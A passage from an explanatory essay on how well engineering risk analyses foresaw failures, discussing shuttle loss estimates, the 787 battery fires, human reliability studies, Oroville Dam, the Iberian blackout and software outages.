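Records from reliability growth testing would be a better source. Engineers running these tests already record every failure they see, and they usually have an FMEA from the design stage. They could check each failure against that list before repairing it, which would measure coverage without relying on voluntary reports. They would need to decide in advance what counts as a match, and the test conditions would still limit the results.

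## How far off the probabilities have been

Calibration is harder to check than coverage. A hospital can count dozens of incidents in a year, but an engineer who gives a reactor a 1-in-20,000 chance of a meltdown each year may never see one. Most of the evidence comes from a few well-documented accidents and from exercises in which several teams estimated the same thing. The estimates were often too low, in one case by a factor of several hundred. Teams were usually better at ranking dangers than at estimating their probabilities.

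### The space shuttle

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000, according to Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* accident. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

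The managers did not have 100,000 flights on which to base their estimate. They argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether the phrase meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer for the launches, had looked at the record instead. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. With special care the failure rate might fall below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle used two solid rocket boosters, which doubled the risk. In the end, one of the 270 boosters NASA flew on shuttles destroyed its vehicle, a rate between Feynman's figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

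*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of exactly one loss in 25 flights was 25 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴, or about 20%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability was 0.025%. The outcome was therefore about 790 times more likely if the engineers were right. Someone who had initially thought the managers' figure 100 times more credible than the engineers' should then have favored the engineers' figure by odds of nearly 8 to 1.

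A single accident can't narrow the estimate much further. A risk of 1 in 12 per flight gives a 26% chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights, so the record fitted 1 in 12 at least as well as 1 in 100.

NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in the 135 flights made before the programme ended in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares later findings with two other early estimates, the Wiggins and Weatherwax analyses. The last column shows how many losses each estimate implied over the whole programme.

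| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. With so few events, the average risk could plausibly have been from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. Of the four estimates, only the two higher ones fall in that range.

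The average also doesn't show how much the risk changed over time. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's probabilistic risk assessment of the shuttle and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage, and put it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. If that is right, even the engineers were about eight times too optimistic about the early flights.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35%. Between the two, the total risk rose by about 80%, because more debris struck the shuttle after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank.

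This reconstruction is not an independent check on the early estimates, because it also comes from a PRA and the analysts already knew which two failures had destroyed shuttles. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have expected about two losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. That difference could easily be chance, so the record is consistent with the figure but doesn't confirm it.

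Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much of the early risk a good analyst could have calculated at the time. In their reconstruction, they reduced the risks from debris and booster failure, the two dangers that the accidents had exposed, to their much lower modern values. Just before the *Challenger* flight, the full reconstructed risk was about five times the risk that remained after this change. On this estimate, a detailed PRA in 1986 would have found about a fifth of the danger.

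They found similar gaps for other rockets by counting real failures. In the first flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total risk was about ten times the part they attribute to known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. Delta had almost no gap. Its designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable. This fits Downer's view that engineers can trust their estimates more when a design changes slowly.

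### The Boeing 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic found flames at the battery that starts the aircraft's auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on another 787 over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (burst its seal and let out gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. That is one event every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two events so soon would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

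The prediction was based on experience with a different product. The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 large lithium-ion cells in industrial use, and none had failed. A 787 battery has eight cells, so if each industrial cell had run for two years, the rule of three would support a failure rate below one in 10 million hours for a whole battery.

But this applies only to industrial cells in industrial conditions. GS Yuasa's FMEA did not compare how or where the two kinds of cell would be used. An aircraft battery has to deliver a very large current to start an engine, sometimes in the cold. When investigators simulated repeated engine starts, a joint in one cell heated to 157°C, hot enough to melt the thin sheet between the cell's electrodes.

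Boeing's analysis also had the wrong mechanism for a battery fire. Its engineers had listed "battery vents smoke/fire" as a catastrophic hazard, so a researcher measuring coverage would count the Boston fire as predicted. But the engineers believed only overcharging could cause it, and they designed protections meant to make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. They had also listed a short circuit inside a cell, but assumed the worst result would be smoke from that cell.

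In Boston, a short circuit in one cell caused thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. The other seven cells overheated in turn. The safety assessment had not analysed this spread from cell to cell, so the fault tree had no branch for the fire that occurred, and more precise failure rates would not have corrected that omission.

Boeing based its assumption on a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent. But the test was a single trial at a mild temperature, on a battery that differed from the final design and was not electrically grounded as it would be in the aircraft.

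After the two failures, American and Japanese investigators ran five more nail tests under various conditions, and thermal runaway spread in three of them. When results vary this much, one test isn't enough. If the chance of spreading is about one half, a team that runs a single test has about an even chance of concluding that the problem doesn't exist.

The smoke estimate was wrong partly because it relied on a poor comparison. The fire estimate was wrong because the calculation left out fires that spread from cell to cell, and even a wide range around the industrial failure rate would not have given a probability for those.

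### Predicting what operators will do

Many accident sequences include a step at which the operators either rescue the plant or fail to. Analysts estimate the chance that they fail with human reliability analysis (HRA), which uses features of the task, such as time pressure, training and the quality of the instruments. This estimate has a large effect on the calculated probability of an accident. If a sequence needs one pump failure and one operator error, and two analysts put the chance of that error at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, their accident probabilities will differ a hundredfold even if they agree about the pump.

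Researchers can test these estimates without waiting for accidents by putting real crews in a simulator. For the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 14 crews of licensed operators faced simulated emergencies at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts made blind predictions of how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks. The laboratory staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the group that reviewed the analysts' work didn't see the crews' results until it had finished.

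Each emergency came in an easy and a hard version. In one emergency, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the leaking generator. All 14 crews managed this in the easy version. In the hard version, the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 did not finish in time.

Even after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the analysts' estimates for the burst-tube emergency typically differed by a factor of about 100. In a second emergency, the loss of the water supply to the steam generators, they differed by a factor of about 10.

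Many teams underestimated the hardest tasks. One gave a failure probability of 0.025 to a task that every crew failed. Another gave a probability of 0.02 to failing to find the leak without the radiation readings. At that probability, the chance of seven or more failures among 14 crews would have been about four in a billion.

Both of these teams had assumed that once a crew opened the correct emergency procedure, it would no longer need to diagnose anything, but the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps. In the hard version of the water-supply emergency, some crews were so absorbed in the procedure that they did not react to the falling water levels displayed in front of them. The teams' calculations therefore left out the most difficult part of the job, much as Boeing's had left out the spreading fire.

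Analysts also overestimated the chance of some failures. In that emergency, seven of ten crews failed to start a backup method of cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. The analysts also had to predict whether a crew that missed this deadline would then fail to start the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. Many thought the first failure made the second much more likely, and one team put the chance of a second failure at 0.31. All seven crews recovered in time, because they got new information as the state of the plant changed.

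No method always ran high or always ran low, which makes the estimates harder to correct. A method that gave one of the highest probabilities for one task might give one of the lowest for the next. The NRC study warns regulators about this because they often assume that a particular method is inherently cautious and use it to decide which errors they can safely ignore.

As a group, the analysts were better at ranking the tasks by difficulty than at estimating the probabilities. Their combined estimates for the burst-tube emergency put the four hardest tasks in the right order. They did not clearly separate the five easier tasks, but the crews' results barely separated some of those either. Individual teams often got the order wrong, and some gave nearly the same probability to tasks of very different difficulty.

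Almost every team in Norway used a different method, so the researchers could not tell whether the methods or the people caused the disagreement. A second study, at an American plant, separated the two effects by assigning most of the methods to at least two teams each. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted the performance of four crews. These analysts could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors, as they would for a real probabilistic risk assessment.

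They did better. Most teams ranked the four tasks correctly, apart from some confusion between the top two, and teams that used the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other. But many again underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest task, which all four crews failed. Four crews is a small sample, but the true probability of failure was probably above 47%. All the teams recognised that the easiest task was easy, but they disagreed widely about how often a good crew fails at such a task.

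Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Several analysts had taken part in the Norwegian study, and most of the others knew its results. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) add in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* that teams that gave similar probabilities sometimes had different reasons for them. One team might expect the crew to misread the situation, and another might expect it to carry out the right action too slowly. A plant manager could not use the probability alone to choose a remedy, because the first problem would need better instruments or training in diagnosis, and the second would need a simpler control panel.

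### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Analysts also disagree when they assess a whole plant. In a European exercise called ASSURANCE, seven experienced teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage site. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by orders of magnitude (Lauridsen and colleagues, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, 2002).

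Differences of that size can build up from modest ones. Suppose an accident happens only if a pipe breaks, a valve stays open and an alarm fails. If one team's probability for each is five times another's, their estimates for the accident will differ by a factor of 125, even though neither team has made an obviously unreasonable choice.

The teams that used probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents ranked highest. For example, if one team's source gives failure rates that are all ten times as high, every accident on its list becomes ten times as likely and the order stays the same. Teams that ranked accidents only by potential harm came to very different conclusions, since the worst imaginable accident may also be one of the rarest.

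This is reassuring for an engineer deciding which pipe to reinforce first. It is less reassuring for a regulator who will license the site only if a fatal leak is rarer than once in a million years, because the decision could depend on which team the owner hired. Agreement on the ranking also doesn't prove that the ranking was right. The site had no series of accidents to compare it with, and teams with similar training may overlook the same hazards.

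### A test embankment and experts' ranges

In the 1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to pile earth onto an embankment built on soft clay until it collapsed, a simpler failure to predict than those involving human behaviour or chemical plants. Hynes and Vanmarcke's *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976) describes how seven leading specialists in soil mechanics estimated how much height could be added before the collapse. Each also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer.

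None of the seven ranges contained the actual value. If the specialists had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would have had a 1 in 128 chance of happening. They all used the same soil data, so their errors were probably related, which makes the result weaker evidence than seven independent misses. But the specialists knew the failure mode, the site and the test in advance, and their ranges were still too narrow.

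Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure and correct for this habit. Before experts estimate the unknown quantity, they answer questions from their own field whose answers the organiser already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

Suppose an expert answers ten such questions, and five of the true values fall outside the ranges. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about once in 600 attempts, so Cooke's method would give the first expert almost no weight. Experts also score higher for narrower ranges, which stops them from doing well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organiser then combines the experts' answers to the real question, weighting each expert by score.

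*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) covers about 530 experts and 580 of these questions, from studies since 2006. Most of the experts were poorly calibrated. Combining their full ranges, weighted by performance, gave predictions 65% better on the researchers' measure than averaging their middle estimates. Weighting the ranges equally gave a 46% improvement, so much of the gain came from using the ranges.

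Cooke and colleagues also shuffled experts at random between panels to test whether luck could explain why some did better than others, and found that it could not. Some experts are better at judging their own uncertainty, and a few test questions can help identify them.

Researchers often test the weights on the same questions they used to set them, which can make the weights look better than they are. Cooke and colleagues set the weights on some questions and tested them on the rest, and still found an advantage for weighting. The choice of questions is a harder problem for failure forecasting, because an expert may be well calibrated about the strength of ordinary welds, for which there are plenty of measurements, but badly calibrated about an accident that has never happened.

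### In defence of the estimates

PRA engineers can fairly reply that a few events seldom show whether an estimate of a rare failure was wrong. In the simulator studies, when none of 14 crews failed a task, the true failure probability could have been anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 13 in 100. Two analysts whose predictions differed a thousandfold could both claim the result supported them.

Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall center 1 in 300. An independent consultant gave 1 or 2 in 100.

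Feynman used the engines' test history to estimate their risk of failure. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, with about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed many of the causes, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so that meant one surprise in 500 engine flights. He concluded that nobody could justify estimating the risk of mission failure at less than 1 in 500, even before adding the risk from known problems.

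No shuttle was lost because of its main engines. The chance of flying 135 times without such a loss would have been 64% if the risk per flight had been 1 in 300, and 26% if it had been 1 in 100. So the record doesn't show whether the managers were wrong about the engines, though they were plainly wrong about the shuttle as a whole. Feynman objected that they had no evidence for their figure, and a run of good luck would not have answered that objection.

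Another fair complaint is that judging forecasting by famous accidents makes it look worse than it is. Investigators wrote a long report about the 787's batteries because two of them failed, but nobody writes one about the hundreds of components that performed as predicted.

Selection can't explain an error as large as Boeing's, though. If engineers had made 1,000 such predictions, all correct, and checked each after 52,000 flight hours, the chance that even one would look as bad as the battery prediction did would be less than 10%. Engineers can learn quickly from operating experience that an estimate was far too optimistic, but they need much longer to gather support for a good one.

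Some estimates have held up reasonably well. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is a rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the prediction. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five melts, or about seven times the prediction.

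That error is small for the first estimate of its kind, made before anyone had seen a commercial power reactor melt down on this scale. Some of the error may be bad luck, since if the study's figure were exactly right, there would be about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The comparison is also loose, because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

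The predicted total was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a risk that analysts had properly recognised. The study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling did not allow for instruments as unhelpful as those at Three Mile Island, and no risk analysis of the time covered the operators' actions at Chernobyl.

The shuttle gives a similar result. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, reports that PRA after the accident put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one shuttle, *Columbia*. That is very close to the estimate, though a single loss would also have been consistent with 1 in 30 or 1 in 500. *Columbia* was lost to debris, the danger that the shuttle tile study had pointed to in 1990. Benjamin and colleagues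 estimate that even a detailed PRA before the 87th flight would have found only about a third of the real risk, mainly because analysts did not yet understand how much damage the foam could do.

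## Whether the missed failures could have been foreseen

When a team misses a failure, optimists tend to think it should have searched harder, and pessimists tend to think no search would have found it. Each side can be right about different failures. Three questions help to sort them:

- Did engineers in the field already know the mechanism?
- Did the organisation hold evidence that it applied to this system?
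- Did anyone warn of the failure beforehand?

Suppose a footbridge collapses because a bolt has rusted through. Engineers know that bolts rust. An inspector's photograph of the rust would have given the owner evidence of the problem, and an added note that the bridge might fall would have given the owner a warning.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, someone foresaw the failure and the organisation lost or rejected the forecast. If nobody knew the mechanism, the failure is closer to one of Downer's epistemic accidents, and a more careful team would probably have missed it too. Cases are difficult when an engineer could have worked out the danger from known facts but nobody did.

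Someone has usually worried about something vaguely similar before a failure, so a warning should count only if acting on it would probably have prevented the failure.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, compared with about 57% among readers who had learned that the British won.

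The effect appeared even when the reported result was false. Another group read that the Gurkhas had won and put the probability of that outcome at about 38%, compared with 21% among readers who were told no result. The result readers were given also affected which facts they thought mattered. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to guess what others who didn't know it had said, and they still overestimated how much anyone could have foreseen.

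Every accident investigator already knows the result, as some of the readers did. A note about a crack looks like an obvious warning once the structure has failed, but the same files may mention hundreds of cracks that caused no harm. Investigators can reduce the bias by relying on documents written before the accident and by counting similar warnings that weren't followed by a failure. They can't remove it, because they still choose which documents to read.

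### Oroville Dam

Oroville Dam, in northern California, is the tallest dam in the United States. Its owner, the California Department of Water Resources (DWR), normally releases floodwater through gates into the service spillway, a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long. If the lake still rises too high, water flows over a long concrete weir called the emergency spillway and down a natural hillside to the river.

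On 7 February 2017, water got under the chute through cracks and joints and lifted part of the concrete slab. The fast-moving water then eroded the weak rock underneath. DWR closed the gates to inspect the damage, and the lake kept rising. Over the next few days managers limited the flow down the broken chute, partly because they feared flooding the power station. The lake then flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. The water was only 1.6 feet deep at the weir, but it cut into the hillside so quickly that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave, though the dam held.

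The Independent Forensic Team (2018) examined three earlier reviews in which engineers had tried to predict how the dam might fail. All three used potential failure mode analysis, an American dam engineering method related to FMEA but less strict. In this method, a team brainstorms possible failures, lists what makes each more or less likely, and rules out those it finds too improbable.

The 2004 review took one day and identified a single failure mode, unrelated to the spillways. In a one-day update in 2009, participants noted that water from the emergency spillway might tear up trees and brush, but did not expect it to cut deeply into the ground. They put the spillway's capacity at 445,000 cubic feet per second, but in 2017 it was in serious trouble at 12,500, less than 3% of that.

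The 2014 review was far more thorough. Its 33 participants spent about two weeks on Oroville, which was all the time meant for seven dams. They fully developed 20 failure modes and ruled out another 31. Two of those 31 closely match what happened just over two years later. In one, the chute loses its concrete lining and the rock beneath it erodes. In the other, water from the emergency spillway erodes the hillside, and the erosion spreads uphill towards the lake.

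The team recorded several reasons to doubt that either failure would happen and none to expect one. It believed that the chute was in good condition and that the rock was hard and would resist erosion. It also thought neither failure would cause an uncontrolled release of the lake, which was what the review meant by "failure". For the same reason, it set aside two sequences of events that would bring the emergency spillway into use. The team wrote in its report that using that spillway was undesirable but "it is not considered a failure".

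### How weak rock became sound rock

Geologists who drilled the site before construction described the rock correctly. A 1962 report warned that weathered rock would erode faster and needed protection wherever erosion was critical. The final geology report of 1970 left out the detailed drilling logs and opened with a description of hard, fresh rock. DWR's geologists later believed the hillside was solid rock under three or four feet of soil.

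In 2005 Friends of the River, the Sierra Club and a local river group challenged this belief, using the original records to argue that the rock below the emergency spillway could erode. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dam, asked DWR to look into it. About six weeks after the groups filed their motion, a DWR geologist wrote a memo concluding that the spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode". The drilling logs attached to the memo covered only the ground under the weir, and even those showed deep weathering.

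A 2009 DWR study relied on this memo and assumed that only three or four feet of material could wash away, though a table in the same study recorded weathered rock to a depth of 36.5 feet.

The 2014 team had access to both documents. It also included the geologist from the 2005 memo, who had taken part in all three reviews and whose opinions participants described as "more than strong". At one point the team unrolled maps showing strongly weathered rock where the chute later broke, though some members may not have been at the table. No one on the team specialised in spillways. The structural engineers spent a lot of time on the gates, but nobody took the same interest in the chute, and participants did not remember looking at its drawings.

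The chute had shown signs of trouble for almost 50 years. Cracks appeared above its drains soon after construction, and the drains discharged large amounts of water whenever the spillway ran. DWR and its regulators had come to regard both as normal.

During the emergency, DWR's own geologists and dam engineers went back to the old records. Within days they recognised that the hillside might erode, and they argued against letting water over it. So the records held enough evidence to recognise the risk, but these engineers had just watched the rock under the chute wash away and knew what to look for.

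### What the federal panel concluded

FERC convened a separate panel to examine its own safety programme. The panel's report, *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018), agrees that reviewers had misjudged the rock, but it finds another mechanism equally plausible, one that the Independent Forensic Team considers less likely. Water leaking through the cracks may have washed soil out from under the slab over 50 years. The slab would then have sunk, perhaps by a few inches, and left an edge sticking up into the flow. Water hitting that edge would have forced its way underneath and lifted the concrete.

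Both mechanisms depend on a known weakness. In 1966 the builders laid that part of the chute on soil-like material and anchored it there, although the design called for sound rock. Construction records and photographs showed this, but the 2014 reviewers dismissed the possibility of a chute failure because they thought the chute stood "on solid rock".

The panel found that eight official safety reports over nearly 45 years were often updates of earlier ones, made without rechecking the facts. It also thought DWR had mistaken compliance with regulations for safety.

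Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. Hendron and colleagues accept that the chute gave few visible signs of distress, and that engineers would have struggled to link the drain flows to a coming failure. The forensic team tried to avoid hindsight bias, but it calls the slab failure "inevitable". That word would have been hard to defend in 2014, because the spillway had already survived a release of 150,000 cubic feet per second.

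Soon afterwards, the US Army Corps of Engineers considered what its own method would have concluded. It thought its engineers would probably have identified both failures but judged the risk to be small. The Corps had an incentive to make its method look good, so its admission about the risk is believable. Even a more accurate rating might not have changed much. The forensic team doubts that DWR would have finished any follow-up study before February 2017, because other work had higher priority.

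Perrow defended the people who missed the warnings before Three Mile Island on the grounds that they had thousands of other reports to attend to. That defence is weaker here, because the 2014 team had ruled out only 31 failures, and checking the main reason for each against the files would not have taken much work.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

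Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Generators that absorb reactive power hold the voltage down, so if one disconnects, the voltage rises. Other generators may then disconnect to prevent damage, which raises the voltage further.

Earlier that day, operators in Spain and France had calmed two episodes of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but lines that carry less power tend to have higher voltage. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across several provinces almost immediately after that. Within 24 seconds of the transformer disconnecting, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

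Both countries had automatic defence plans, which worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that planners had built them mainly to deal with a shortage of generation. Disconnecting some customers restores the balance in a shortage, but when the voltage is already too high it can push the voltage higher, because the lines then carry even less power.

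In that sense, planners had not prepared for this event, but they could have found most of the weaknesses behind it. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the usual European limit was 420. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, so the grid could be within its limit and still be about to lose them. Anyone who compared the two rules could have seen that they left no margin.

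Most wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and did not respond to changes in voltage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says Spain's grid operator had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a new rule. Industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that the law did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage at all. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

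The expert panel found that the causes closely resembled those of an earlier incident, in south-east Europe in 2024, and it amended two recommendations from that investigation. Both incidents involved weak voltage control, although in 2024 the voltage fell instead of rising.

No single organisation could see all the other evidence, though each owner could have checked its own equipment. Many plants had protection settings that did not match the requirements, so they disconnected too early. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required. Rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off, and grid operators mostly could not monitor them.

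UKERC concludes that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable", while ENTSO-E stresses that the event was the first of its kind. These views are compatible, because the individual conditions were familiar but the sequence was new. Prevention did not require predicting the sequence, because a larger reserve of equipment for absorbing reactive power could have stopped the cascade in the panel's simulations.

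### The Artemis I heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. Engineers expected its heat shield, made of a material called Avcoat, to char and wear away gradually as it protected the capsule. Instead, charred pieces broke off and left cavities, in more than 100 places according to a 2024 report by NASA's inspector general. The cabin still stayed at a comfortable temperature.

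In December 2024, NASA announced why Orion's heat shield had cracked. The capsule had dipped into the upper atmosphere, climbed and then descended again, which helps it land accurately. Between the two dips, the surface heating fell, but the shield's Avcoat material was still hot enough inside to produce gas. The Avcoat was not porous enough to let the gas out, so the pressure rose and cracked the charred layer.

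The ground tests had missed the cracking because they heated the samples faster than the real flight did, which produced a porous char that gas could pass through. The gentler heating in flight did the damage, although engineers often assume that a part that survives a harsh test will survive a gentler one. When NASA repeated the tests with less heating, it reproduced the cracks.

Engineers already knew that Avcoat gives off gas by design. But they had not tested it under the heating that trapped the gas, and NASA's explanation describes no earlier warning. A reviewer could reasonably have asked whether the tests covered the period of milder heating during re-entry, which would have been much easier than predicting the cracks.

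NASA kept the same type of shield for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in 2026, but changed the re-entry path to shorten the period in which gas had built up. The crew came home safely, but this is only weak evidence that NASA found the right cause, because the Artemis I shield had protected its capsule too.

### Software that mishandles its own errors

The cases so far are all famous accidents, which makes them a poor sample. Ding Yuan and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014) by randomly selecting 198 user-reported failures from five distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data.

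In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. About a third of the catastrophic failures involved very basic mistakes, where the error-handling code was empty, shut down the whole system over a minor problem, or still contained a programmer's note to finish it later. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed 58% of the catastrophic failures.

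Hindsight may have biased that judgement, because the researchers knew which bugs had caused trouble. But they also wrote a program that looks for the most basic mistakes and ran it on nine systems. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found. This shows that engineers can find such bugs without knowing what will fail, though many of the 143 might never have caused an outage.

A large outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 was harder to foresee. Amazon traced it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Several copies of one program ran independently, so updates would continue if one failed. Before installing a new list of addresses, each copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use.

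One copy was running unusually slowly. By the time it installed its list, its check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer list. A second copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted the one just installed. DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer led to any servers, and the software could not repair the damage itself. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but some other services took most of the day to recover.

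Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first, and they have known about such faults for decades. Like almost all the failures that Yuan's team studied, it needed no more than a few machines. But it needed unlucky timing, so a test that only ran each piece of code would not have found it, though one that deliberately delayed one copy might have. The spare copies made the failure possible, which fits Perrow's warning about safety equipment.

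### How organisations lose warnings

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official accident reports for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events build up that contradict the accepted view of a danger, without anyone connecting them. Different people hold different pieces of information. Experts dismiss complaints from outsiders, and a more visible problem can distract everyone from the dangerous one.

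One of his main cases was the Welsh village of Aberfan. In 1963 a local council engineer wrote about the danger of coal waste piled above a school. In 1966 the waste slid down the mountain and killed 116 children and 28 adults.

Turner's account closely fits Oroville, where outsiders warned of the danger in 2005 and an expert dismissed it in a memo. It also fits the Iberian grid, where many companies each held a small part of the evidence. But Turner worked backwards from disasters, so his reports cannot show how often the same scattered signs build up and no disaster follows.

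Reliance on earlier reviews was the most harmful factor at Oroville. By 2014 the team could cite the 2005 memo, the 2009 study and the opinion of an experienced geologist. All three came from one mistaken reading of the rock, so they were not independent confirmations. This resembles a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several pumps. Within the team, DWR's staff relied on the judgement of the outside consultants, who relied on DWR for the geology.

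A team can describe a danger correctly and still dismiss it because the scope of its review is too narrow. The Oroville reviewers asked whether the lake's water would escape, and their answer about the chute may have been right, but nobody asked what would happen if damage to one spillway forced DWR to use the other. Similarly, Spain and Portugal's defence plans dealt mainly with frequency, but the danger came from voltage.

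Schedule pressure is a less convincing explanation for Oroville. Participants in the 2014 review consistently told investigators that the review had no serious time or budget problems, though some DWR staff later said they had needed more time to study the geology beforehand. The pressure was much clearer before the loss of *Columbia*, when NASA's managers were working towards a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. After a large piece of foam came off a shuttle's tank in October 2002, two flights before *Columbia* was lost, they kept flying shuttles without waiting for engineers to finish dealing with the problem.

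### Sorting the cases

The table applies the three questions to these cases and to Three Mile Island.

| Failure | Mechanism known? | Evidence held? | Warning given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes, by the manufacturer and regulator | Yes |
| Oroville emergency spillway | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2005 |
| Oroville chute | Yes | Yes | The 2014 team described it, then ruled it out |
| Iberian blackout | Parts of it | Scattered among many companies | About voltage control, not the cascade |
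| Amazon outage | Yes | In the code | None described |
| Artemis I heat shield | Parts of it | No test with the right heating | None described |

Three Mile Island and Oroville support the view that the missed failures could have been foreseen. In both cases, engineers had the knowledge they needed and someone had described the danger beforehand. The Iberian blackout mostly supports this view too, because the operator knew about an important weakness and fixing it did not require foreseeing the exact sequence of events. The Amazon outage is less clear, because the type of fault was familiar but finding this instance of it would have required an unusually well-targeted test.

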